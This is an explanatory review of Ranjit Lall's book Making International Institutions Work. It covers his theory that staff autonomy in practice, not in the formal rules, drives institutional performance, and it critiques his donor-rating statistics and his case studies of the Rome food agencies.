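# Ranjit Lall's Making International Institutions Work (2023) and its theory of institutional performance

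## Why some international institutions work: Lall's theory

In *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), political scientist Ranjit Lall examines why some international institutions do the job that governments founded them to do, while others do it badly. He argues that governments, by bending shared institutions to their own national ends, do more damage than the out-of-control officials who are often blamed. He also argues that institutions perform better when their staff can act independently of governments in practice, whatever the written rules say.

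Lall is an associate professor of international political economy at Oxford. He worked at the Bank of England and the *Financial Times* before taking a doctorate at Harvard. The book grew out of his doctoral research and took about a decade, according to *Dr Ranjit Lall's book proposes new theory for why international institutions fail*, a notice from Oxford's politics department (DPIR).

### The puzzle and its terms

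Three United Nations agencies in Rome deal with food. The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) runs projects to raise farm output in developing countries, the World Food Programme (WFP) delivers food aid in emergencies, and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) has a broad mandate to end hunger. Almost every sovereign state belongs to all three, and each agency has an executive body made up of a smaller group of members elected for three-year terms. Yet when Lall averaged donor governments' scores for 54 institutions, IFAD ranked 9th, the WFP 11th and the FAO 44th.

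Two leading schools of international relations don't explain why neighbouring institutions with near-identical memberships end up 35 places apart. Realists see institutions as instruments of the powerful, so all of them should serve powerful interests. Neoliberal institutionalists see them as efficient solutions to problems of cooperation, which implies that they should all deliver roughly what their founders wanted.

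Lall defines an international institution as a formal body with members and a permanent staff. This excludes treaties and resolutions, which have no staff and so do no work that could go well or badly. The definition covers mostly intergovernmental bodies, but also public–private partnerships and some non-governmental bodies.

Lall defines performance as how far public and private stakeholders judge that an institution has made lasting, cost-effective progress towards its goals. Those goals include the purposes in its founding document, the aims its staff actually pursue, and the narrower administrative tasks involved in pursuing them. Lall looks for progress on all of these because a food agency can run its procedures smoothly without feeding anyone, and hunger can fall for reasons unrelated to the agency.

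Lall defines performance by the judgements of people who deal with an institution rather than by its results. Mandates such as ending hunger far exceed any agency's budget, and some jobs cost more than others, so a raw comparison of outcomes or spending would penalise the institutions with the hardest work. People who deal with an institution can allow for its circumstances. They can also be ill-informed or swayed by reputation, so the definition's reliability depends on how varied and well-informed the judges are. The definition excludes openness and fair procedure because Lall treats them as possible causes of good performance, which leaves open whether accountability helps or hurts.

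### The case against the officials

Lall wants to overturn what he calls rogue-agency theory, which has an economic form and a cultural one. In the economic form, often illustrated with Frankenstein's monster, officials pursue larger budgets, wider powers and better perks, and get away with it because governments see only part of what they do. Some of this work treats officials as monopoly suppliers of services that states need, and some treats them as agents whom their principals, the member states, can neither fully monitor nor bind by contract. Both versions predict moral hazard, meaning that officials take risks with the institution's purpose because others bear most of the consequences.

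The cultural version does not assume that officials are selfish. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore argue that a bureaucracy's authority comes from working by impersonal, general rules. It also uses those rules to define the world it deals with, such as who counts as a refugee or what development means. But the same respect for rules can leave bureaucracies "obsessed with their own rules at the expense of primary missions". Barnett and Finnemore use "pathology" only for dysfunction that comes from bureaucratic culture, and they define dysfunction as behaviour that undermines the organisation's stated goals. For example, staff may treat a procedure as an end in itself, or apply a general template to a country it does not fit. Barnett and Finnemore also criticise the economic version because an analysis of principals and agents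 has to specify in advance what the agents want, which the theory itself cannot supply.

Lall objects first that if autonomy causes dysfunction, it should do so in every institution, which makes it hard to explain why some do well or why governments keep founding new ones. His second objection is that the evidence is narrow. The economic studies mostly concern the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and Barnett and Finnemore rely on three cases. Two of these, UN peacekeeping and the UN refugee agency, look better in later and fuller studies, partly because staff had discretion. The first objection is a little harsh on Barnett and Finnemore, who said they were not proposing any law of the form "if X happens, then Y must follow" and set out to explain how such behaviour becomes possible or likely. But their account doesn't explain the Rome rankings.

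### Officials near the mission, states drifting from it

Lall accepts that officials have their own interests but denies that these usually conflict with the institution's purpose. An official who wants a bigger budget will get one more easily if donors think the institution is effective. An official who wants more authority needs legitimacy, because international bodies rely mostly on persuasion. Good results are one of the surest ways to earn that legitimacy.

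Surveys and ethnographic studies also suggest that many officials are strongly attached to their institution's mission. This attachment may come from colleagues, from the work itself, or from the kind of people who apply. Governments also have good reason to screen recruits for commitment. If officials were as wayward as rogue-agency theorists suppose, we would need to explain why governments keep hiring such people.

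States follow a different path, which Lall names the Jekyll and Hyde problem. Before an institution exists, governments look for gains they can share. Once it exists, they face a standing temptation to use it for narrow national ends at the expense of the agreed purpose, which is what Lall means by state capture. He gives three reasons for the change:

- An institution designed to serve one country would attract few willing members, and if the powerful state had to bribe or force the others to comply, it might as well act alone.
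- A working institution is worth capturing. It offers information about other countries, a pool of other people's money, and the legitimacy of seeming to speak for the international community.
- Its activities create winners and losers whom nobody could fully foresee at the founding, and the losers start to push back.

A change of government or a new programme that threatens a domestic industry can start the process. Members who jointly update a policy to suit new conditions are still serving the common purpose, so this does not count as capture. Lall expects such efforts to stand out because they are rare and involve many states acting together. This test works for clear cases but less well when each side in a dispute claims to be following the mandate.

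An appendix to the book puts the shift into algebra. An institution can produce collective goods, which benefit all members, or particularistic goods, which benefit one. Let *v* be the amount of particularistic goods that a state would give up for one more unit of the collective good, and let *p* be the cost of that unit, also in particularistic goods. States that plan jointly add up their valuations and keep funding the collective good until the sum equals the cost. A state that considers only itself stops when its own valuation equals the cost:

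- at the founding: *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ = *p*
- afterwards, for each state *i*: *v*ᵢ = *p*

In a hypothetical example, three identical states each value a further unit of a collective good at 10 − *C*, where *C* is the quantity already supplied, and each unit costs 6. If the states plan together, they solve 3(10 − *C*) = 6 and supply 8 units. If each acts for itself, it solves 10 − *C* = 6, and supply stops at 4 units. At that point, a little more of the good would be worth 18 per unit to the three states together, three times its cost, but no single state has a reason to pay for it.

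Lall's formal model assumes the shift and does not explain it. States maximise joint welfare first and their own welfare later, and undersupply then follows as it would for any public good. The model also gives powerful states no special role in the second stage, although the book's prose treats them as the main culprits. The argument therefore depends on the three verbal reasons. The break between the two periods is probably less clean than the name "Jekyll and Hyde" suggests, since Lall himself expects founders to keep some control in order to protect national interests.

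### Why written guarantees fail

A similar problem arises in monetary policy. A government that promises low inflation may later be tempted to break its word, and one remedy is to let a central bank with legally protected independence set monetary policy. The same remedy could be proposed for an international institution.

Lall argues that the rules protecting an institution's policymaking are hard to enforce because no authority stands above the member states. The institutions have only weak means of punishing members that break these rules. Members could police one another, but each would rather leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Charities and campaigners seldom see such breaches and have more pressing concerns. Powerful states are best able to enforce the rules, but they often have the most to gain from ignoring them.

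The other difficulty is that founders cannot anticipate every future conflict when they try to give staff enough freedom to do the job while keeping enough control to protect themselves. When an unforeseen conflict arises, the formal remedy is to amend the rules, which typically requires the consent of a large majority. Bypassing the rules is quicker, but it damages a state's reputation. The political scientist Randall Stone has argued that powerful states therefore follow the rules in ordinary times and override them only when important interests are at stake, and that weaker states largely acquiesce. Lall expects breaches to be more frequent, harder to predict and more bitterly contested than Stone does.

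Lall's theory depends on a distinction between de jure and de facto policy autonomy. De jure policy autonomy is the freedom that an institution's formal rules give its staff to decide which problems to take up and how. De facto policy autonomy is the freedom they have in practice. Lall predicts that performance rises with de facto autonomy and has no consistent relation to de jure autonomy.

### What autonomy consists of

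Lall divides policy autonomy into three parts. Staff have more autonomy when they set the agenda by proposing policies, drafting the budget and preparing the governing body's programme of work. Governments start bargaining from the first draft, so whoever writes it narrows the range of possible deals.

Staff also need voting rules that stop any single state from blocking their proposals. A simple majority with equal votes does this, whereas consensus gives every government a veto. Weighted votes with a high threshold favour the largest shareholders, as at the IMF and the World Bank, where the United States alone can block major decisions.

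The last part is money that doesn't come from governments, either donations or the institution's own earnings from loans, investments and fees. When states supply all the funds, they can cut the budget or earmark contributions for purposes they like, and often the threat of doing so is enough to influence the institution.

### Where autonomy comes from

Lall traces this freedom to an institution's daily work rather than to rules. One source is the operational alliance, in which an institution shares authority and works over a sustained period with partners such as charities, firms, research bodies, networks of regulators or other international institutions. A relief agency may have local charities deliver its food, for example. Partners gain money, contacts and standing from the alliance, and their reputations become tied to the institution's, so they have a reason to defend it. They can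 lobby governments at home, publicise the harm that meddling does, supply expertise that strengthens the staff's proposals, and bring in funds. The link between these funds and autonomy is close to true by definition, since money from non-state partners is already one of the three parts of autonomy.

Many partnerships are decorative, and Lall does not expect those to help. What counts is depth, the number of alliances, and breadth:

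- Depth means that partners exchange real resources or services at some stage of the policy process, from setting the agenda to enforcement.
- A larger number of alliances allows a larger coalition, with more pressure to apply and more help to give.
- Breadth brings together partners with different strengths. Campaigning groups are good at public pressure, research bodies at technical knowledge, and firms and foundations at money.

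The other source is concealment, which Lall calls stealth. Governments cannot easily steer work they cannot see or do not understand. Lall sorts common governance tasks by how much effort and expertise states need to monitor what staff are doing.

| Governance task | Example | Monitoring cost | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating agreements | World Trade Organization hosts trade negotiations | Low | Delegates are in the room |
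| Monitoring compliance | International Labour Organization collects reports on its conventions | Low | States usually supply the information themselves |
| Capacity building | UN Industrial Development Organization transfers skills and equipment | Low | Recipient governments request the help and carry it out jointly |
| Designing interventions | IMF sets policy conditions for its loans | High | The work needs specialised economic and local knowledge |
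| Allocating resources | World Bank lends for development projects | High | Judging projects takes expertise that state delegates often lack |
| Implementing operations | UN Children's Fund (UNICEF) delivers aid to children | High | Staff work far from headquarters, in many places |

Even within a task, some work is harder to monitor, and some IMF programmes get closer scrutiny than others. Where monitoring is hard, governments have less information to make their own proposals or object to the staff's. They also hesitate to cut a budget when they cannot tell who would lose by it. Institutions can also earn money from their specialised knowledge, through fees and advice.

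Rogue-agency theorists would accept nearly all of this, including the claim that officials gain freedom when states lack information. But they expect that freedom to harm performance, while Lall expects it to help because he thinks states face more dangerous temptations than officials do.

### Feedback and the limits of the theory

Autonomy and performance then affect each other. An institution that performs well produces more shared benefits, so a government that captures it has more to lose. It also gains a reputation for competence and neutrality, which makes interference look worse, and attracts donations from non-government sources. These effects give its staff more freedom and help them perform even better. In a failing institution, the reverse happens. Governments have less to lose by interfering, the institution becomes known for muddle and politics, and donors and core functions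 move elsewhere. Lall expects both processes to slow down and settle, so that institutions with middling beginnings can end up far apart in autonomy and performance.

Lall also argues that changes in autonomy start the process, and that a burst of good performance from another cause would not, because stakeholders must see that autonomy produced the success. This is one of his less convincing steps, because a government thinking of exploiting a popular and useful institution has something to lose whatever made it popular and useful. His second reason, that such a burst may not last long enough to matter, is better. He expects little feedback on the sources of autonomy themselves, because alliances mostly grow out of practical needs and institutions seldom change their basic tasks.

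The theory covers any institution with a staff in which states are actively involved as members, funders or partners. It explains less about informal groups such as the G20, which has no permanent secretariat. An institution need not be large for the theory to apply, since a few capable officials can draft a budget or build alliances. Lall doubts that design matters when rules lack enforcement, but he exempts arrangements such as dispute settlement and sanctions, where enforcement is relatively strong.

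### Are officials really closer to the mission?

Freedom from governments helps only if the staff would use it better than the governments would. This is the weakest premise in the argument. The best outside check on it is Ege's *What International Bureaucrats (Really) Want* (2020), which reviews 39 journal articles on the staff of international organisations. Ege classified each article by whether it portrayed officials as following professional norms or calculating consequences, and as serving the organisation's collective goals or narrower ones.

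Twenty of the articles described responsible behaviour, in which officials pursue the mandate out of professional commitment. Nine described slacking, the self-interest that economists warn of, and five described pathological behaviour, in which norms and culture lead officials away from collective goals. The remaining five described obedience, in which officials serve the mandate because they know governments are watching.

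In total, 25 of the 39 articles attribute a collective orientation to officials, which favours Lall. But the five articles on obedience fit his theory badly, because in those cases oversight keeps officials obedient, and more autonomy might make them less so. Without those five, about half the sample supports him. The figures also count articles rather than officials, and Ege notes that some of the articles deduce preferences from theory instead of observing them.

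In some of the articles that Ege reviewed, officials pursued narrower goals, serving their own unit, their home country, powerful states or local interest groups. One study found that when World Bank and IMF staff used their discretion in assessing the risk of a country's debt, they tended to favour countries politically aligned with the major shareholders. This is the state capture that Lall fears, but it works through expert discretion, which his theory treats as a defence. He could reply that such staff lack autonomy in practice. That may be true, but then technical complexity protects them less than he suggests. Local interests may also capture the staff, which raises a similar doubt about alliances, since a partner with a stake in the institution may want something other than its success.

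Lall's theory requires only that officials be closer to the institution's mission than states are. Ege's review cannot test this because it did not measure states. Lall argues that his prediction holds even if motives are mixed among both states and officials. Some governments may sincerely want the collective good, but if even one powerful state gains from a narrow policy, it can trade favours with the others, and the result still falls short. Some officials may want harmful policies, but autonomy will still help as long as officials on average support good performance more than states do.

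By this reasoning, the theory fails if a larger share of officials than of states has preferences far from what good performance requires. Lall states this condition himself. It is fair, but a head count is a crude way to apply it, because one powerful government or agency head can outweigh dozens of others. Preferences are also hard to observe, so it is more practical to test the premise by results. If institutions whose staff had more freedom in practice performed no better than the rest, the premise would be in serious doubt.

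## The statistical evidence from 54 institutions

Lall tests his theory on the Performance of International Institutions Project (PIIP), a dataset he built from donor governments' ratings of 54 institutions between 2008 and 2018. Institutions whose staff have more freedom in practice get clearly better ratings, while the freedom written into their rules makes almost no difference. Causation is harder to establish, mainly because the freer institutions also do different kinds of work.

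### From donor ratings to a performance score

The ratings come from five national aid agencies and the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN), an association of 18 donor countries. These donors wanted to know which institutions used their money well, and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 made the question more pressing.

| Evaluator | Institutions | Indicators | Sets of ratings | Main sources |
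|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 42 | 4 | 42 | Consultations, public submissions, diplomats' reports, outside data |
| Denmark | 18 | 7 | 33 | MOPAN's surveys, the British evaluation |
| MOPAN | 26 | 20 | 49 | Surveys in many countries, documents, interviews with officials |
| Netherlands | 38 | 6 | 116 | Diplomats' reports, MOPAN's surveys, the British evaluation, documents |
| Sweden | 23 | 2 | 64 | Diplomats' reports, documents |
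| United Kingdom | 41 | 12 | 117 | Consultations, interviews, field visits, outside data |

The 421 sets of ratings cover 293 institution-years (one institution in one year). The 51 indicators cover the delivery of results, financial management, strategic management, and the use of information about performance. Lall leaves out the evaluators' scores for accountability, gender equality and the environment, which fall outside his definition of performance.

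Lall combines each evaluator's indicators into a single score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation between institutions. Sweden's index is the simplest, with a weight of 0.64 on external effectiveness and 0.77 on internal effectiveness. An average institution scores 0, and a hypothetical one a point above average on both indicators scores 0.64 + 0.77 = 1.41. Across the evaluations, the weighted sum captures 56 percent of the variation on average, and the next best one captures 18 percent.

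The method gives more weight to indicators on which institutions differ widely, whether or not those indicators matter most. In the 2011 British index, "focus on poor countries" has the heaviest weight, ahead of "delivery of results".

The five institutions with the best average scores all lend, fund or deliver aid. They are the World Bank, the Private Infrastructure Development Group, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the vaccine alliance Gavi, and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's arm for private investment. The five worst, none of which is mainly a funder or a relief agency, are the UN bodies for industrial development, disaster risk reduction, education and culture, and trade and development, along with the Commonwealth Secretariat.

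Donor governments are member states, so their evaluations might favour institutions that serve them. Lall replies that foreign ministries took no direct part in the evaluations, although three evaluators relied mainly on reports from ministries and embassies. He also argues that self-serving donors would favour institutions they control, which would hide the effect he is testing for. This is a good answer to the charge of simple favouritism.

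Lall also points out that the six indices have an average correlation of 0.49, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Denmark and the Netherlands both drew on the British evaluation and on MOPAN's surveys.

### Autonomy in practice and on paper

Nobody had measured de facto autonomy across these institutions, so Lall surveyed senior officials, mostly in the office of their institution's head. He received responses from all 54 institutions between 2013 and 2015, and again in 2018 and 2019 from the 45 that had since received new ratings.

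Lall's index of de facto autonomy has seven items and runs from 0 to 6. Three yes-or-no items record whether staff propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the governing body's agenda. The fourth gives 1 for majority voting, 0.5 for a supermajority and 0 for unanimity, and the fifth multiplies that score by 1 if members have equal votes and by 0 otherwise. The last two, taken from financial accounts, are the share of contributions from non-state donors and the share of income the institution earns itself.

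The index of de jure autonomy scores the same seven items from the institution's written rules. For the two money items, it asks only whether the rules allow such income. Here is how an invented institution would score on both:

| Item | In practice | Under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Staff propose policies | 0 (committees of governments do) | 1 |
| Staff draft the budget | 1 | 1 |
| Staff prepare the agenda | 1 | 1 |
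| Voting rule × equal votes | 0 × 1 = 0 (consensus) | 1 × 1 = 1 (majority) |
| Non-state contributions | 0.10 (a tenth of contributions) | 1 (allowed) |
| Independent earnings | 0.05 (a twentieth of income) | 0 (rules are silent) |
| **Total** | **2.15** | **5** |

Across the real institutions, the two indices have almost no correlation (−0.05). Without the money items, which the two indices score differently, the correlation is −0.19. Practice departs from the rules in both directions. Staff generally have more power over the agenda than the rules give them, but in almost half the sample, at least one governing body works by consensus even though its rules provide for majority voting.

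Officials might exaggerate their freedom, particularly at a successful agency. To limit this, Lall did not tell them he was studying autonomy, and he asked about procedures rather than opinions. He also sent the survey to a second senior official in a third of the institutions in each round, and the answers matched every time.

That makes outright exaggeration unlikely, but the questions are crude. Staff answer yes whether they draft a budget freely or to suit a powerful government. The ratings also begin in 2008, five years before the survey, so officials had to answer questions about some years retrospectively.

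### Counting alliances and tasks

Lall's index of operational alliances multiplies three quantities:

log(number + 1) × depth × breadth

Depth is the share of alliances that involve substantive joint work at some stage of policymaking. Breadth is the share of five partner types that appear in at least one alliance: charities and campaign groups, private-sector bodies, other intergovernmental organisations, research bodies, and public–private partnerships.

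A hypothetical institution with 50 alliances, 80 percent of them substantive, and four of the five partner types scores log(51) × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 2.5. Another with 300 alliances, only 30 percent of them substantive, and two partner types scores log(301) × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 0.7. The logarithm makes each further alliance count for less, so doubling the first institution's alliances to 100 would raise its score only to about 3.0. The average among the actual institutions is 1.83.

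Lall counted alliances from institutions' own websites, using archived copies for earlier years. He judged about a fifth of them to be purely symbolic. He accepts that institutions may not list every partner, but says other sources were inconsistent or did not cover every institution. Well-run institutions may also keep better websites, which would make good performers seem to have more allies than they do.

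For governance tasks, Lall simply recorded whether each institution performed each of the six kinds of work that his theory sorts by monitoring cost.

### What goes with good ratings

Lall uses regression to compare institutions that differ in autonomy but are otherwise alike in measured respects. His main analysis controls for the number of member states, how far their votes in the UN General Assembly diverge, and how many policy areas the institution covers. He measures all of these a year before the rating.

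Each extra point of de facto autonomy is associated with a rise of 0.69 in the average performance score. An increase of one standard deviation (1.05 points) is associated with a gain of 0.73, which would move an institution from the median to the 74th percentile. A one-standard-deviation increase in de jure autonomy (1.37 points) is associated with a gain of only 0.03, which would move it from the median to the 52nd percentile.

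The table shows the estimated gain in each performance index from a one-point increase in de facto autonomy. The two-stage figures come from a method explained below. The last column gives the number of individual indicators with a statistically significant link to autonomy, meaning a link that chance alone would produce less than 10% of the time.

| Ratings used | Plain regression | Two-stage estimate | Indicators with a significant link |
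|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.62 | 0.94 | 3 of 4 |
| Denmark | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0 of 7 |
| MOPAN | 0.28 | 0.30 | 4 of 20 |
| Netherlands | 0.69 | 0.94 | 6 of 6 |
| Sweden | 0.96 | 1.26 | 2 of 2 |
| United Kingdom | 0.94 | 1.15 | 11 of 12 |
| Average of the six | 0.69 | 0.91 | |

The link with autonomy is positive for every evaluator and for 48 of the 51 indicators. It is weakest in MOPAN's ratings, which is awkward for Lall because MOPAN runs large surveys of governments, charities, academics and firms in developing countries. MOPAN's indicators for the achievement and sustainability of results show no significant link with autonomy. Lall attributes the weak Danish and MOPAN results to smaller samples and fewer indicators of results and efficiency. He may be right, but most of the support for his argument still comes from the British, Dutch, Swedish and Australian ratings.

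Lall runs a second set of regressions to find out where de facto autonomy comes from. One standard deviation more on the alliance index goes with 0.49 more points of autonomy, from the median to the 78th percentile. De jure autonomy again has no clear effect. The tasks mostly behave as the theory predicts:

| Governance task | Monitoring cost | Difference in de facto autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Designing interventions | High | +1.23 |
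| Implementing operations | High | +1.12 |
| Allocating resources | High | +0.51 |
| Facilitating agreements | Low | −1.09 |
| Monitoring compliance | Low | −0.37 (not significant) |
| Capacity building | Low | −0.18 (not significant) |

Lall enters each task in a separate regression, but designing interventions and implementing operations have a correlation of 0.83. Mostly the same institutions perform both tasks, so the two estimates are not independent confirmations.

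### Which way the effect runs

In Lall's theory, freedom improves an institution's performance, and good performance also wins it more freedom. A plain regression mixes the two effects. Economists have the same difficulty with prices and quantities. Two-stage least squares is meant to separate the effects by using outside factors that directly affect only freedom or only performance.

To estimate the effect of autonomy on performance, Lall predicts each institution's autonomy from its alliances, tasks, age and other characteristics. He then tests whether institutions with higher predicted autonomy get better ratings. If these characteristics do not depend on the ratings, the prediction leaves out any autonomy that an institution gained by being well rated. To estimate the reverse effect, he predicts performance and tests whether institutions with higher predicted performance have more autonomy.

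By this method, an increase of one standard deviation in autonomy raises average performance by 0.95, from the median to the 86th percentile. An increase of one standard deviation in performance also raises autonomy, by 1.12 points on average, from the median to the 95th percentile.

Lall concludes that autonomy has a larger and more consistent effect on performance than performance has on autonomy. The effect is certainly more consistent, since six of the seven estimates of autonomy's effect on performance are significant, compared with only eight of the 21 estimates of the reverse effect. But it is not larger on the average index, where the 0.95 gain in performance is about 0.8 standard deviations and the 1.12 gain in autonomy is about 1.1.

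The reverse estimates are also shaky. According to the book's main text, each model includes one of the three hard-to-monitor tasks as a direct influence on autonomy and uses the other two only to help predict performance. But in Lall's theory, all three affect autonomy directly. The estimate for the average index ranges from 0.52 to 1.55, depending on which task he includes. The figures support the idea that autonomy and performance reinforce each other, but they can't show which usually starts the process.

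### Does autonomy cause the good ratings?

The two-stage method works only if alliances and tasks affect ratings solely through autonomy. This is doubtful for alliances, because a charity that delivers an agency's food improves the agency's results whether or not it also protects the staff from governments. Lall conceded in an earlier article, *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), that partners could raise performance directly by filling gaps in an institution's capacities. In the book he therefore repeats the analysis without using alliances to predict autonomy, and the estimate for average performance falls only slightly, from 0.91 to 0.85.

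Differences in institutions' tasks are a bigger problem, because aid agencies do the rating and may value work that resembles their own. A body that vaccinates children or finances roads also has results to count, while one that hosts trade talks may have little to show a donor even when it does the job well. The task of facilitating agreements has a correlation of −0.65 with the British ratings and −0.64 with de facto autonomy. An institution's tasks could therefore produce both its autonomy and its good ratings, even if autonomy did nothing for performance.

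Lall's checks do not rule this out. He controls for issue areas such as health, education and humanitarian aid, but institutions in the same area can have different tasks. A health body, for example, can set standards or buy vaccines. The natural test is to add the six tasks to the main regression on performance, which he does not do in his published checks.

Development banks raise a similar worry. They receive high ratings, and most of the nine institutions that earn over half their own income are development banks. A bank funded entirely by its own earnings gains a full point on the autonomy index, which is almost one standard deviation. Weighted voting lowers its score, because unequal votes reduce the voting component to zero, but most other institutions score little on voting anyway.

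The book reports no test that removes all the development banks, or that drops earnings from the index. These are the nearest checks, with the estimated gain in average performance for each point of autonomy:

| Change to the main analysis | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Allow for work on economic development | 0.72 |
| Allow for membership of the World Bank Group | 0.64 |
| Allow for annual income | 0.58 |
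| Remove unusually influential observations | 0.57 |

All of these estimates remain significant. Without the banks, the result would probably be weaker but still hold, although only a direct test could settle that. Lall's data are available for download, so other researchers can run this test and the one on tasks.

Autonomy and performance hardly changed within any institution over the period, so Lall could not test for cause and effect by checking whether ratings rose after staff gained autonomy. The 293 institution-years therefore amount to a comparison of 54 institutions, most of them observed several times. His uncertainty estimates account for the repeated observations, but any lasting trait he did not measure, such as a strong professional culture or a mandate that is easy to fulfil, could still explain both autonomy and performance.

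The sample also favours large, well-known bodies, because evaluators chose institutions mainly by how much money they had given each one. Its mix of issue areas is close to that of intergovernmental organisations in general, except that it has too many humanitarian agencies. Removing three of those raises the estimate slightly, to 0.74. Lall warns against extending the results to institutions with small budgets and few members.

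### The 2017 article and the Stockholm project

Lall's 2017 article measured the performance of 53 institutions using early ratings from five governments, but not MOPAN's ratings. De facto autonomy was again associated with better ratings, and the association was significant for every evaluator except Denmark. De jure autonomy had no significant effect. These results are reassuring, but they are not an independent replication, because the same author used many of the same ratings and the first round of the same survey.

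Lall's 2017 analysis used different measures from the book but reached much the same conclusion. Its autonomy index had six items and did not include whether votes were equal. Its alliance index covered depth, shared goals and partners' resources, while the book's covers depth, number and breadth. Instead of the six tasks, Lall measured technical complexity, partly by the share of senior managers with a relevant graduate qualification. Alliances and complexity both predicted de facto autonomy, so the idea that this autonomy comes from an institution's daily work does not depend on one set of measures.

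The relationship between rules and practice is less stable. The correlation between de jure and de facto autonomy was 0.35 in the 2017 article and −0.05 in the book. The article reports the 0.35 as not significant, but a correlation of that size among 53 institutions would easily pass an ordinary significance test. Lall also changed his prediction, from a weak positive relationship in the article to none in the book. It is safer to conclude that written rules are a poor guide to practice than that they have no bearing on it.

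The political scientist Jonas Tallberg leads a Stockholm University project, *The Performance of International Organizations*, that studies when and how formal design shapes performance. It uses data from 1950 to 2010 on the policies that organisations produce, whereas Lall, who finds that design hardly matters, uses donors' ratings. An organisation with majority voting may pass dozens of resolutions a year that governments then ignore, which would give it a high output and a poor rating. Design could therefore affect how many decisions an institution makes without affecting how well donors think it does its job. The two approaches would conflict only if the extra decisions also led to better results.

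## Case comparisons of seven food and health institutions

Lall traces seven institutions from their founding, using archives, evaluations and more than 140 interviews, to find out what governments did to the less free ones and how staff responded. Donor ratings can show that freer institutions do better, but they don't include this history. The chapter *Performing for Scraps* compares the three food agencies in Rome, and the next chapter compares four health bodies in Geneva: the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's joint programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS), the vaccine alliance Gavi, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

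### How the comparison works

Lall chose institutions that are alike in most respects but differ in autonomy and performance. Whatever they share, such as a headquarters city or near-universal membership, can't explain why some perform better. The three food agencies differ by less than half a standard deviation on 11 of 14 background characteristics, and the four health bodies do so on nine. The health bodies are less alike because Gavi and the Global Fund are outside the UN and have charities, firms and research organizations among their members.

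| Institution | Autonomy in practice | Autonomy under the rules | Alliances | Average performance | Hosts negotiations between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAO | 1.22 | 5.00 | 1.05 | −0.84 | Yes |
| WFP | 3.53 | 5.67 | 4.65 | 0.81 | No |
| IFAD | 3.82 | 4.50 | 2.75 | 0.40 | No |
| WHO | 1.39 | 4.00 | 1.61 | −0.49 | Yes |
| UNAIDS | 1.10 | 4.50 | 1.39 | −0.57 | Yes |
| Gavi | 3.61 | 2.00 | 3.22 | 1.49 | No |
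| Global Fund | 3.16 | 2.00 | 3.52 | 0.83 | No |

Lall picked cases that differ in both autonomy and performance, so the new evidence comes from their histories, not from the match between autonomy and performance. The histories could have contradicted his theory if, for example, the archives had shown officials padding their budgets while governments pressed for results.

### How governments took over the FAO

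The FAO's founders gave its staff wide powers in 1945. The director-general could propose policies, draft the budget and set the agenda, and members decided most matters by simple majority. An Executive Committee of 9 to 15 independent experts supervised the work, an arrangement that no other intergovernmental organisation had.

In 1946 the FAO's first director-general, John Boyd Orr, proposed a World Food Board to steady farm prices, hold an emergency reserve and send surpluses to countries short of food. The United States was sympathetic at first but came to oppose the plan. American officials feared that it would lower export prices, prevent them from using food aid for political ends and disrupt plans for a world trade body. Britain, which imported much of its food, feared that extra demand would raise prices.

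The two governments avoided a vote by insisting that an intergovernmental commission study the plan. The commission rejected the plan and recommended replacing the Executive Committee, whose expert members had been friendlier to Orr, with a council of 18 governments. The experts protested that national interests would sway such a council, but it replaced them in 1947.

FAO staff tried again in 1949, proposing an International Commodity Clearing House that would buy surpluses for dollars and sell them cheaply to countries whose currencies could not be exchanged for dollars or gold. The United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and France led the opposition. The rules still provided for majority voting, but members increasingly worked by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block the plan. Members set up a committee of governments instead. Its 1954 guidelines required countries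 to import a minimum amount of food commercially before they could receive aid.

These episodes are good evidence that governments took control despite the FAO's rules, but weaker evidence that this made hunger worse, because nobody knows whether either of the untried plans would have worked. Lall notes that the number of undernourished people stayed near 850 million from 1970 to 1990, but that number depends on far more than the FAO, as his definition of performance allows.

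Poorer countries later pursued their own interests in the same way. They became a majority as colonies gained independence, and in 1976 they helped elect Edouard Saouma as director-general over the American candidate. A South American delegate told Lall that these countries wanted to redistribute benefits "even if the price was discord, waste, and programmatic incoherence". This admission by a government's own delegate is stronger evidence than an official's complaint about governments. Rich countries responded by freezing the budget, withholding contributions and earmarking money for their own priorities.

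An independent evaluation in 2007 found the FAO in "a serious state of crisis". It attributed the crisis to mistrust among governments, and between some governments and the staff, and found that the FAO delegated less authority than comparable bodies. In its staff survey, 93 percent strongly supported the FAO's goals, which suggests lack of staff commitment was not the main problem.

### How the WFP and IFAD gained room to act

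The WFP began in 1961 as a three-year experiment run jointly by the UN and the FAO. Its staff had little formal power, but by the mid-1970s they were quietly drafting projects and submitting them on behalf of recipient governments. The governing committee almost never rejected them.

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) still vetted the World Food Programme's (WFP) policy papers and interfered in its finances and hiring. James Ingram, who led the WFP for most of the 1980s, asked the UN for help, and UN lawyers agreed that the FAO had exceeded its legal authority. A 1990 review recommended making the WFP fully independent, and the WFP's governing committee adopted the proposals in 1991. Charities such as CARE and Save the Children helped the WFP by lobbying Washington not to veto projects on political grounds. During the Cold War, WFP staff won approval for projects in Cuba, Nicaragua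 and Vietnam despite American opposition.

The WFP helped almost 45 million people in 1990, up from under 15 million in 1975. It spent about 6 percent of its money on administration, less than a third of the FAO's share. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that the WFP was widely seen as the most efficiently managed of the three Rome agencies.

IFAD's main constraint was that its founding rules barred it from supervising the projects it financed. Rich countries led by the United States had insisted on this because they did not want another operational agency. Other institutions, including the World Bank, supervised the projects instead, and IFAD's staff came to believe this was harming results.

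In 1996 IFAD reviewed the problem jointly with four of those institutions. The next year its members voted to let staff supervise 15 projects as an experiment, although the treaty still forbade this. IFAD's evaluation office later found that these projects did better on almost every measure of implementation. Members amended the treaty in 2006, and by 2013 IFAD was supervising more than 90 percent of its projects.

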